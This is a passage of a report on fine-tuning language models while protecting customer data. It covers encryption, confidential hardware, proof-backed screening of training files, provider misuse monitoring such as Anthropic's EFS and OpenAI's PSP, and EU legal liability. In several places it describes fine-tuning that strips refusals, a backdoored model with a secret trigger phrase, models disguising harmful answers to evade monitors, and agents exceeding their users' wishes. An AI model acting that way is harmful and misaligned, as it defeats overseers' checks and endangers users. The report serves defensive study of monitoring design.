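for any two inputs *x* and *x′* and any output *y*. Here *M* is the process that adds the noise, *d* is the distance between the inputs, and *η* controls the strength of the protection. If *ηd* is 0.1, no output is more than about 1.11 times as likely for one input as for the other, so the provider can hardly tell which one the hospital sent. If *ηd* is 5, the ratio can reach 148, and the output may give the input away. A smaller *η* needs more noise, which usually makes the model worse.

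The protection that noise gives depends on where it is added. *SAP* (2025) distinguishes protection against people who use the finished model from protection against the provider. Noise in the gradients makes it harder for users to extract a patient's record, but the provider running the training still reads every letter. To hide the letters from the provider, the hospital has to add noise before it sends anything.

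SAP combines this second kind of noise with split learning, and adds less of it to the tokens that matter most for the task. It improved measured privacy by 65% on film-review sentences and reduced performance by 1%, but sorting reviews is an easy case because the correct answer reveals little about the text. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on noisy numerical summaries of prompts instead of the prompts themselves, and reported little loss of performance compared with training without noise.

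### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025), in *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, use it to divide the work in each layer:

$$y = \underbrace{W \cdot \text{Enc}(x)}_{\text{provider}} + \underbrace{BAx}_{\text{customer}}$$

The customer encrypts its activations *x*, and the provider multiplies them by the original weights *W*. The customer decrypts the product, adds the output of its own small adapter *BA*, and encrypts the result for the next layer. The provider learns neither the text nor the adapter.

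The calculation is accurate but extremely slow. One training step on 16 tokens, with a model of 1 billion weights, took 57 minutes and 38 seconds on a laptop graphics chip. At that speed, one pass through 1,000 letters of 200 tokens each would take 500 days. Many chips could share the work, but it would still cost far more than ordinary training.

The method also assumes that the customer may know the original weights. A hospital that can decrypt *Wx* for any *x* it chooses could send a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere and get back one column of *W*. About 2,000 such requests would roughly reveal a matrix with 2,000 columns. The design therefore suits customers who want to train an open-weight model on rented computers, but it would not protect the weights of a closed model.

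### Protected hardware

Protected hardware lets a program work on readable data that the computer's owner can't see. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a system in which the chips encrypt the data in memory and on the links between them, with keys the operator never has. The hardware also signs a measurement of the software it has loaded, a step called attestation. The hospital compares this measurement with that of the program it agreed to, and releases the key to its letters only if they match. The provider can load its weights under the same protection, so the hospital can't read them.

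On eight Nvidia B200 chips, this made training 10 to 13% slower in the recommended number format and 24% slower in another. Answering prompts was 1 to 3% slower in well-configured systems and 30 to 40% slower in badly configured ones. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports a slowdown of 4 to 8% on the older H100.

These studies measured speed and assumed the systems were secure. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) points out that everyone has to trust the hardware vendor, and lists several known kinds of attack on such systems. Even so, Google Cloud already rents protected machines with H100 chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). The split, offsite and encrypted designs are research prototypes.

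### Checks that survive the secrecy

All these designs are meant to stop the provider from reading the data, but file scans, example scoring and the best audits require the provider to read it. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the same conflict for encrypted prompts, where the secrecy that protects honest customers also hides malicious ones.

With offsite tuning, the provider gets the trained layers back and can test or repair the complete model. But the customer runs the training, so the provider can't limit the number of passes or give suspicious examples less weight. In split learning, the provider may never hold the whole customised model, and a malicious customer could attach different layers during a safety test. PrivPair avoids this by leaving the provider with a complete model. Under Frery's encryption scheme, the adapter never leaves the customer, so the provider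 can't examine the data or the result.

A provider in split learning might be able to score the activations it receives, much as DataShield does. But activations that contain enough information for screening may also contain enough to reconstruct the text, so preventing reconstruction would probably make screening less effective. Protected hardware is a better basis for compromise because it allows a program to read the file without exposing it to a person.

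### A classifier that releases only pass or fail

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype for testing models inside protected hardware. An auditor loads encrypted test questions and code, and the developer loads an encrypted model. The hardware publishes one overall result, with a signature that ties it to digital fingerprints of the exact model, questions and code.

A provider could adapt this to training data by loading a moderation classifier onto the hardware while the hospital loads its letters. The hardware would release "pass" or "fail" with a fingerprint of the file, and the training program would accept only a file with that fingerprint. The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip, mainly because it ran without graphics chips. Asad and Grunseid's measurements suggest that protected graphics chips would remove most of the difference.

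The hospital would still need to know what the classifier looks for. A curious provider could substitute one that passes a file only if it mentions a particular patient. The provider could rule this out by using the same classifier for every customer, publishing its fingerprint and letting an independent auditor inspect it. The provider wouldn't have to reveal the classifier's thresholds to customers.

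The hardware for this is available as a product, and the signed model test exists as a prototype, but screening customer files this way has only been proposed. Microsoft's private workspace also keeps only a verdict, but customers have to rely on Microsoft's description of what happens there.

Encryption could in principle replace the hardware. Min and colleagues' prototype runs Llama Guard on an encrypted prompt and returns

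$$Z = gY + (1 - g)R$$

plus some noise that hides traces of a blocked answer. *Y* is the model's answer, *R* is a fixed refusal, and *g* is 1 for a safe prompt and 0 for a harmful one. The customer receives the answer or the refusal, and the provider never learns which. Across three classifiers, the encrypted decisions matched the ordinary ones 99.7% of the time. Llama Guard itself was only moderately useful, reducing the average success rate of attempts to get around the model's refusals from 11.0% to 7.1%. The prototype checks prompts, and encrypted training would face the much greater delays that Frery and colleagues measured.

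### Screening by the customer, with proof

The hospital could screen its own file before training. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside service that scores encrypted descriptions of an AI agent's planned actions in 0.176 seconds each. The customer's own software then decrypts the score and decides whether to allow the action. A similar service for training data would help careless customers, but malicious ones would ignore the result, so the provider needs proof that the file passed.

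A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation on hidden data gave a certain result. The hospital first sends a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the file without revealing it. It then runs the provider's classifier on the file and computes a proof that the committed file passed. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes the general idea, in which a dataset's owner privately computes a function of it and releases the answer with a proof.

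*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how long it takes to prove a language model's main operations on 512 tokens. Proving them took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second. If a small classifier needed 50 seconds for each of 1,000 letters, the proof would take the hospital about 14 hours, which seems tolerable for an occasional job.

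The provider also has to know that the training used the screened file. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) does not cover threats from forged or freely chosen datasets, but a malicious customer could screen a harmless file and train on another. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, propose also proving each training step, and report that this takes 17 to 31 seconds per step. Liang and colleagues consider such proofs impractical for large language models, and cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per step for an image model. Training inside protected hardware would be simpler, because the hardware could check the file's fingerprint.

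Even a perfect proof would not improve the classifier, so Qi's harmless-looking examples would still have passed. Customers would also need a copy of the classifier, and an abuser could privately test as many versions of a file against it as they liked. If the classifier runs inside the provider's protected hardware instead, the provider can at least count the attempts. Proof-backed screening of fine-tuning files is still a proposal, though prototypes exist for some of its parts.

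### Testing only the finished model

A provider could skip screening the data and test only the customised model. OpenAI and Microsoft already run such tests in addition to checking files. But testing the model alone catches less, as Egler's experiments showed when the standard benchmark caught less than the fully equipped auditor. Comparing weights with TRACE and routinely repairing every model could narrow the gap without opening the file.

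Testing a customised model can itself threaten privacy. Liang and colleagues warn that trained models can memorise and leak sensitive examples, so a curious provider could ask the model about patients instead of weapons. The hospital could require the tests to run inside protected hardware with a fixed set of questions, or ask for noise to be added to the gradients during training.

Liang and colleagues' prototype covers the case where the customer holds the finished model. The customer commits to the weights before the provider chooses the test texts, so the customer can't train the model to pass that particular test. The customer then returns the score with a proof. But the customer needs all the weights to compute the proof, so the prototype doesn't work for a hospital using a closed model.

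### Appeals when nobody may look

The screening program might reject the hospital's file, since letters about overdoses, assaults and self-harm could easily trigger a check for violence and self-harm. If the program releases only "fail", neither the hospital nor the provider's staff will know which letters caused the problem. In Min's system, the classifier gives no explanation for a refusal, and the provider doesn't know that one has occurred.

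A rule that rejected any file with at least one flagged example would often reject harmless files. Llama Guard flagged 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts (1.8%) in Min's test. At that rate, the rule would reject about 84% of harmless files with 100 examples, assuming independent errors. The provider could tolerate a small share of flagged examples, but it would have trouble choosing the right share. It also wouldn't know how many of the rejected files were harmless unless someone read them.

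The program could return the flagged letters only to the hospital, encrypted with the hospital's key. The hospital would then understand the decision, but the provider would have to trust the hospital's explanation, and a malicious customer would also learn which of its examples were flagged. Alternatively, the hospital could send the provider a fictional letter that triggers the same rejection. A reviewer might then see that the classifier mistakes clinical notes for harmful advice, though the fictional letter wouldn't prove that the real ones are harmless.

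A reviewer could also ask limited questions about the hidden file. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that lets auditors request calculations on committed data. The hospital could prove, for example, that most of the flagged letters follow its standard discharge form. But an abuser could use the same form, and counts cannot fully replace reading the text.

The most practical solution is probably to have a clinician whom both sides trust read the disputed letters on the hospital's premises and report only whether the rejection was right. The fingerprint would confirm that the letters came from the rejected file. The hospital would have to check that its data protection duties allow this, and one more person would see a few of the letters, but only if the hospital chose to appeal.

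## Detecting misuse without keeping customer conversations

A customised model can pass every test before deployment and still do harm once people use it, as Qi's model with a secret phrase could have. A thief may steal an honest customer's login details and misuse a model that is safe in the customer's hands. An AI agent may also go beyond what its user wanted. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of an agent exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. The provider has to monitor the model in use to catch any of this.

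Providers can do some monitoring without storing conversations. A classifier can check each prompt and response as it passes, block the harmful ones and discard the text. This works even for customers with zero data retention, but it fails when every request looks harmless by itself.

### Harm spread over several conversations

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described such a case to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security engineer might ask either question in ordinary work, but the two together may point to a cyberattack.

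Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* adds the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Pogorelec mentions a real operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

A little arithmetic shows how much a system loses by forgetting. If a request is *r* times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user, and the requests are independent, then

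$$\text{odds of an attack after } n \text{ requests} = \text{odds before} \times r^{\,n}$$

Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and attackers are three times as likely as other users to send a certain kind of request. After one such request, the chance that the sender is an attacker is about 0.03%. After ten, it is about 86%, but a check that assesses each request on its own would still put it at 0.03%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats requests as independent, which real ones rarely are.

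Even under a zero data retention agreement, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers. Those results would not be enough to detect the misuse in Houze's example, because the question about remote access would probably get a low score and becomes suspicious only when read with the earlier question. The system needs the text of both questions, or a fairly detailed summary, so somebody has to store one or the other.

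### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for all prompts and responses on its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and the 5.2 versions of both, which Anthropic added on 9 November. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is on general sale, while only approved partners get Mythos. Business customers with zero data retention had to turn storage on or stay with older models. Nothing changed for individual subscribers because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

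By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored text. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to store flagged conversations for up to two years.

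In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called it essential for catching attacks that span several requests. Many businesses did decline to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation also declined, because it would have had to expose its private test questions to run its verified tests on the model.

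Anthropic's willingness to lose sales makes its stated reason more believable, but it doesn't show that 30 days is the right period or that the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. To judge that, one would need to know how many attacks the stored conversations revealed that a request-by-request check had missed.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, Anthropic announced an alternative in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), customers can keep conversations in their own cloud accounts, with their own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. They send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate.

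Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. Many accepted human review of flagged conversations but insisted that their own staff do it. Rules limit who may see privileged legal material or drug safety reports, and the customers' teams already have the necessary training and clearance. Companies can choose separately whether to use customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud companies for the storage.

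Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that EFS had reached public beta by 24 November. Each alert, which Anthropic calls a Safety Case, contains no prompts or responses, and customers can feed it into their existing security software. On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment. Support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come at the end of November. Customers who choose EFS lose some functions, including batch processing.

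While they wait for EFS, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic can withdraw this arrangement, for instance in response to misuse. It still checks these customers' individual requests, but it has temporarily given up the monitoring across requests that it called essential. It presumably considers the risk acceptable because it selects the companies.

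### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI had already announced its own answer on 19 August, in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It wanted to keep offering zero data retention on its most capable models, and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing (PSP) that would add monitoring across conversations:

1. The customer sends a prompt and the model responds, as usual.
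2. The text goes into storage that the customer controls, or onto OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff have no copy of the keys.
3. An automated system examines related interactions together. It looks for patterns such as repeated probing of the safeguards, coordination between accounts, threats disguised as research, or an agent that keeps going after its user has told it to stop.
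4. If the system finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
5. OpenAI uses this signal to decide whether to take action against the account. The customer can investigate in its own records and, if it wants to appeal, choose which of them to show OpenAI.

The one exception to zero data retention is images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report such material.

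The weak point is the last step, when OpenAI may have to decide whether to suspend a customer based on a label, without being able to read what the customer wrote. A security firm flagged for a severe cyberattack could clear itself only by sharing confidential work. If it refused, OpenAI couldn't tell whether the firm was protecting its clients or hiding an attack.

The first testers included Microsoft and Databricks, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

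### A smaller difference than in August

In August, Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to have reached opposite conclusions. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, interviewed for CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), thought Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the evidence and the provider to keep only the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has since moved most of the way to OpenAI's position.

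OpenAI's position was also less absolute than its announcement suggested. By late November, its documentation on data controls offered PSP in two forms. A customer who wants true zero data retention has to set up its own storage and meet further technical requirements. Under the other form, Private Retention, OpenAI reserves the right to exclude a model from zero data retention for particular customers, after written notice, and to keep their conversations in encrypted logs on its own servers. A third arrangement, Safety Retention, allows OpenAI to store conversations that its classifiers have flagged and let people read them, when it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

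| Arrangement | Where conversations are stored | Who can read flagged ones |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30-day rule | With Anthropic or the cloud company | Approved reviewers |
| Anthropic, EFS with all options | Customer's cloud account | Customer's staff |
| OpenAI, zero data retention with PSP | Customer's storage | Customer's staff |
| OpenAI, Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI's servers, encrypted | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
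| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI's servers | OpenAI's reviewers |

The two companies still differ mainly in their defaults. A business that wants Anthropic's best models has to accept storage of its conversations unless it qualifies for an exception, while one that OpenAI has approved for zero data retention keeps that arrangement unless OpenAI makes an exception. For a hospital choosing between them, the exact wording of its contract may matter more than either company's announcement.

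### Leaks, court orders and trust

Any stored conversation can leak, and a court can demand it. In *The New York Times*'s copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never had their data. In September, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* pointed out that neither company had addressed whether a lawsuit against it could reach logs on a customer's servers.

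If customers keep the logs themselves, a break-in at one customer would expose only that customer's conversations, whereas a break-in at a provider's central store might expose those of thousands of companies. But a customer that used to have no logs now has 30 days of them to protect. The Next Web notes that storage by the provider is awkward for European companies to approve under the GDPR and the rules for health and financial records.

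The other objection concerns trust. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* distinguishes "our employees can't see it" from "our systems can't see it". Software has to decrypt the conversations to find patterns in them. If the provider writes and updates that software, the customer has to trust that it sends out nothing except the alert. A customer who holds the keys can withdraw access after losing confidence, but the software will already have read the earlier conversations.

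Gogia thinks this kind of monitoring is feasible, since the security industry has worked with derived signals for a generation. He thinks the hard part is verification. OpenAI promised a technical paper for September, and its documentation now refers customers to a PSP whitepaper and a set-up guide, so they have more information than they did in August. But a paper describes a design, and customers also need to know that the running software follows it. Attestation by protected hardware could provide that evidence.

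Outside inspectors could also help. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. If their work extends to PSP, they could check the claim that matters most to customers, that OpenAI receives only a category and a severity.

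Customers who keep their own logs gain control but also take on work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security teams at regulated firms that they must now staff the alert queue themselves. A large bank has people for this, but a small clinic using the same model may not, which could leave alerts unread and misuse undetected.

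### Do the programmes cover customised models?

Both companies designed these programmes for their models in general, and their documents contain little about customised ones. According to OpenAI's documentation, fine-tuning jobs and uploaded files are not eligible for zero data retention, Private Retention or Safety Retention, and OpenAI keeps them until the customer deletes them. A hospital could therefore have zero data retention for its daily prompts while its training file of old letters stays on OpenAI's servers.

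OpenAI's documentation lists eligibility by interface and doesn't specifically cover conversations with a finished customised model. The interfaces through which customers reach such a model are eligible, so it probably gets the same treatment as a standard one. A customer with sensitive data should still ask OpenAI to confirm this in writing. The question will matter less over time at OpenAI because the company is closing its fine-tuning service.

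Anthropic's 30-day rule applies only to the six models on its list. Claude 3 Haiku, the one Claude model that Amazon's customers could fine-tune in July, isn't among them, so the rule doesn't cover customised versions of it. Anthropic's tables of features covered by EFS don't list fine-tuning. This gap is fairly harmless while the only customisable Claude dates from 2024, but it would become serious if Anthropic let customers fine-tune a model as capable as Fable.

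### What counts as normal for a customised model

A provider that extended this kind of monitoring to customised models would first have to learn what normal use looks like. For example, a security company might train a model to write reports on its clients' weak points. Its honest employees would routinely ask about software flaws, remote access and detection, so Houze's two questions would hardly distinguish them from an attacker. If the earlier calculation assumed that an attacker was only 1.2 times as likely as an honest user to send each request, instead of 3 times, the chance of an attack after ten requests would be 0.06% instead of 86%.

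Misuse might be easier to detect when a customer's model does one narrow task than when it serves as a general assistant. If an insurer's model sorts claims into categories thousands of times a day, a single question about breaking into a computer network would stand out.

In both cases the monitor needs a baseline, and a new customised model has no history. The provider cannot use other customers' activity instead, because nobody else uses that model. The training file could serve as the baseline, since it contains examples of what the customer intends to do, but only if a program is allowed to read it. Otherwise the provider would have to wait some weeks for a pattern to form, and any abuse that began on the first day would become part of that pattern.

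Fine-tuning can also remove some of the signs that a monitor looks for. An attacker who tries hundreds of versions of a forbidden request leaves a long trail of refusals. A model that has lost its safety training may comply at the first attempt and leave no such trail, although the harmful answer itself should then be easier to spot. If the model disguises its answers, as two of those in Egler's experiments did, the harmful answer would be hidden too. A monitor would need to recognise the disguise, and would be more likely to do so if the provider had audited the training file.

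Who receives the alert matters even more when the customer has changed the model. Sending it to the customer makes sense if a thief has stolen an employee's password or an agent has misbehaved. But if the customer removed the model's refusals on purpose, the alert shows the abuser which conversations were flagged. Anthropic's announcement of EFS describes flags that go directly to the customer and doesn't mention a copy for Anthropic. Without one, Anthropic would have to rely on its separate checks of individual requests. PSP gives OpenAI a category and a severity, which are too little to prove abuse but enough to justify auditing the customised model again. OpenAI can do that without reading any conversations.

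## Who answers for a customised model in law and contract

Suppose a Dutch online pharmacy fine-tunes a closed model on five years of chats between its pharmacists and patients, and puts it on its website as a medicines assistant. The assistant wrongly tells a patient that two drugs are safe to take together, and the patient ends up in hospital. The pharmacy blames the provider's model, the provider blames the pharmacy's data, and the patient knows nothing about either.

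Regulators can fine the provider or the pharmacy under the EU's AI Act or its data protection law, the GDPR. The patient's compensation depends mostly on liability law, and the contract between the two companies helps determine which of them bears the cost. The tests differ under each of these laws and the contract, so a company that isn't responsible under one can still be responsible under another.

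### When fine-tuning makes the customer a legal provider

Most duties under the AI Act fall on "providers". A provider is anyone who develops a model or an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, so the legal term covers more than companies that sell fine-tuning. The pharmacy almost certainly becomes the assistant's legal provider by offering it under its own brand. It therefore has to make sure users know they are talking to an AI, a duty that has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

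The Act contains no test for when a business that customises a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) becomes the modified model's legal provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training computation as an indicator of such a change, and its *General FAQ* gives the same figure. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

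A common estimate of training computation is six operations per weight per token:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens. If the model has 100 billion weights and the pharmacy trains on 10 million tokens, the job takes about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. An original training run of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations is roughly ten million times larger. To reach a third of it, the pharmacy would have to train on about 28 trillion tokens, equivalent to repeating its job every day for 7,600 years. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Commission has not specified whether smaller modifications add up over time, and advises customers to keep count of them.

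Customers of a closed model often can't find out or estimate how much computation it took to train the original. In that case, the Commission instead uses a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> if it is not. Even the lower figure is more than 5,000 times the computation the pharmacy used.

The Commission's guidelines and FAQ differ on when a customer becomes a legal provider. In the guidelines, computation is only an indicator of significant change, which CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes as the core test. The FAQ is more categorical, presenting customers as becoming providers specifically when they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. A customer who removed a powerful model's refusals with a tiny training file might therefore be a legal provider under the guidelines but not under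 the FAQ.

With a hosted service, it isn't clear who modifies the model. The pharmacy supplies the data, but the provider runs the training and keeps the weights. In a footnote, the European Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor when a customer fine-tunes through an API. If the provider counts as the modifier, the customised model is arguably a later stage of the provider's own model, and the provider's existing duties continue. The counterargument is that the provider trains the model on the pharmacy's behalf and at its request. The footnote is also awkward for cloud companies that host open-weight models, because they control the weights of a model that somebody else developed.

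### Computation is a poor measure of danger

In Qi's experiment, fine-tuning on ten examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. If each example had 200 tokens and training made five passes over them, fine-tuning the 100-billion-weight model in the same way would take a thousandth of the pharmacy's computation. The Commission concedes that computation is an imperfect proxy for a model's generality and capabilities, and it is a much worse proxy for the loss of safety training.

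The threshold is easier to defend as a way of deciding who should carry the duties. Customers can estimate computation before they start, and a shop that trains a model on its own chats avoids the paperwork of an AI developer. The Commission also reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold would change systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, and since 2023 providers have had reason to expect that a few examples can weaken refusals. On this view, the duty stays with the company that can test the customised model and switch it off. Making an abusive customer a provider in law would also achieve little, because someone who disguises a harmful training file is unlikely to document it honestly.

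This defence doesn't work for open-weight models that customers train on their own computers. The developer never learns about the job, and the customer stays far below the threshold, so in practice the modified model may go unassessed.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a test that considers both computation and whether the modification introduces or amplifies a risk. This test would cover the ten-example job, but it would also require the pharmacy to judge a change in risk that specialists find hard to measure, on a model whose weights it can't inspect. For hosted models, the provider is much better placed to judge this.

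### What the provider of a powerful model owes

Under the AI Act, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations are presumed to meet the first condition. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass this threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite calls from experts and governments. If the threshold were raised tenfold, the presumption would no longer apply to the model in the pharmacy example.

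For now, the model's provider must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply for as long as the model exists. One piece of bad medical advice is hardly a systemic risk, since the term refers to large-scale harm. But a malfunction can be a reportable incident if it leads to serious harm to a person's health, so the patient's hospital stay might still oblige the provider to file a report. The provider would first have to hear about the case, probably from the pharmacy.

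Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Commission then focuses on whether they keep their commitments under the Code, and may count doing so in their favour when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information, including about modifications to their models. The Code gives weaker protection than an official technical standard, which would create a legal presumption of compliance. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any standards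 for general-purpose models.

One commitment in the Code concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Signatories must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. A provider could apply this to fine-tuning by making one manager responsible for the risk from customised models and having someone else check whether the pre-deployment tests work.

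Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible for documenting smaller modifications, except perhaps when the customer markets the modified model under its own name. The Act leaves a gap in this documentation because it does not require the customer to tell the provider what was changed.

### High-risk uses and the Digital Omnibus

A separate part of the Act covers high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Whether these rules apply depends on the system's purpose, not the amount of training. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a company that uses a general-purpose system and a prompt template to filter and rank job applicants. The company becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system even though it has not changed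 the model's weights. It must then manage risks, control the quality of its data, document the system, arrange human oversight and have the system assessed before use.

The medicines assistant could also become high-risk as a medical device. Software with a medical purpose can count as a medical device, and if device law requires an outside body to assess it, the AI Act's high-risk rules apply too. Much depends on how the pharmacy describes the assistant. Under draft guidance that Mayer Brown summarises, a system offered for broad use counts as high-risk unless its legal provider excludes the high-risk uses. Inviting customers to "ask anything about your medicines" could therefore bring the assistant under the high-risk rules.

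In 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission fines for those models; disclosure by new chatbots |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models from before August 2025 |
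| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and education |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

If the assistant harms a patient this winter, the high-risk rules won't yet apply, but medical device law may. If an assistant is already in use when the rules take effect, they generally won't cover it until its design changes significantly.

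Such a change may not be the pharmacy's choice. Schnurr gives the example of a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside a high-risk system with a newer version. This may require a new assessment, depending on whether the first one allowed for it. Customers of a retired model such as GPT-4.1 have to make this kind of replacement. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still working on guidelines about when a modification is substantial.

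### Whose purpose does a safety scan serve?

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The pharmacy is the controller of its patients' chats. To turn them into training data, it needs a legal ground and, because the chats concern health, also one of the narrower exceptions for sensitive data. The provider that trains on the file is normally a processor. It may use the data only on the pharmacy's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. If it uses the data for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use.

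Whether a safety scan crosses this line is debatable. The provider can argue that the pharmacy bought a service that includes a scan and, by signing the contract, instructed the provider to run it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has guidelines on controllers and processors that allow a processor to offer a standard service and choose technical details, provided the customer makes the final decision to approve the service. A scan meant to keep the pharmacy's own assistant safe fits this description fairly well.

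The argument is weaker when the scan mainly protects the provider. The pharmacy can't turn it off or see the threshold, and the provider may use the result to suspend the pharmacy's account. If the provider also keeps flagged chats to train a better classifier, which the pharmacy never asked for, it is probably a controller for that use and needs its own legal ground. An interest in preventing misuse might be enough for ordinary data, but not for health data.

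The AI Act doesn't solve this problem, because its general duty to reduce systemic risk is a weak basis for claiming that the law requires the provider to read pharmacy chats. The Digital Omnibus allows companies to process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, as Mayer Brown notes, but searching for harmful training data has a different aim. The Commission and the Board plan joint guidelines on how the AI Act and data protection law fit together, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

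Microsoft scans the file automatically and keeps only the verdict, which limits the intrusion, but an automated scan is still processing, so the question of whether the provider is a controller or a processor remains. The answer also affects who pays damages, because a processor owes them under the GDPR only if it broke the duties that apply to processors or went outside its instructions. The pharmacy and the provider would both be safer with a contract that specifies the scan, its purpose and how long the provider keeps the results. Any use for the provider's own purposes should have a separate legal basis. The pharmacy can reduce the problem by removing names and other identifying details before it uploads the chats.

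### What the contract shifts to the customer

Because the AI Act leaves much of the question of responsibility open, lawyers advise providers to settle it by contract. Orrick recommends that providers require customers to report modifications, supply documentation and accept audits. Providers could also restrict certain kinds of fine-tuning and make customers reimburse any fines caused by the customer's breach. Schnurr proposes that the AI Office publish voluntary standard contract terms, which would help small customers who have no power to negotiate.

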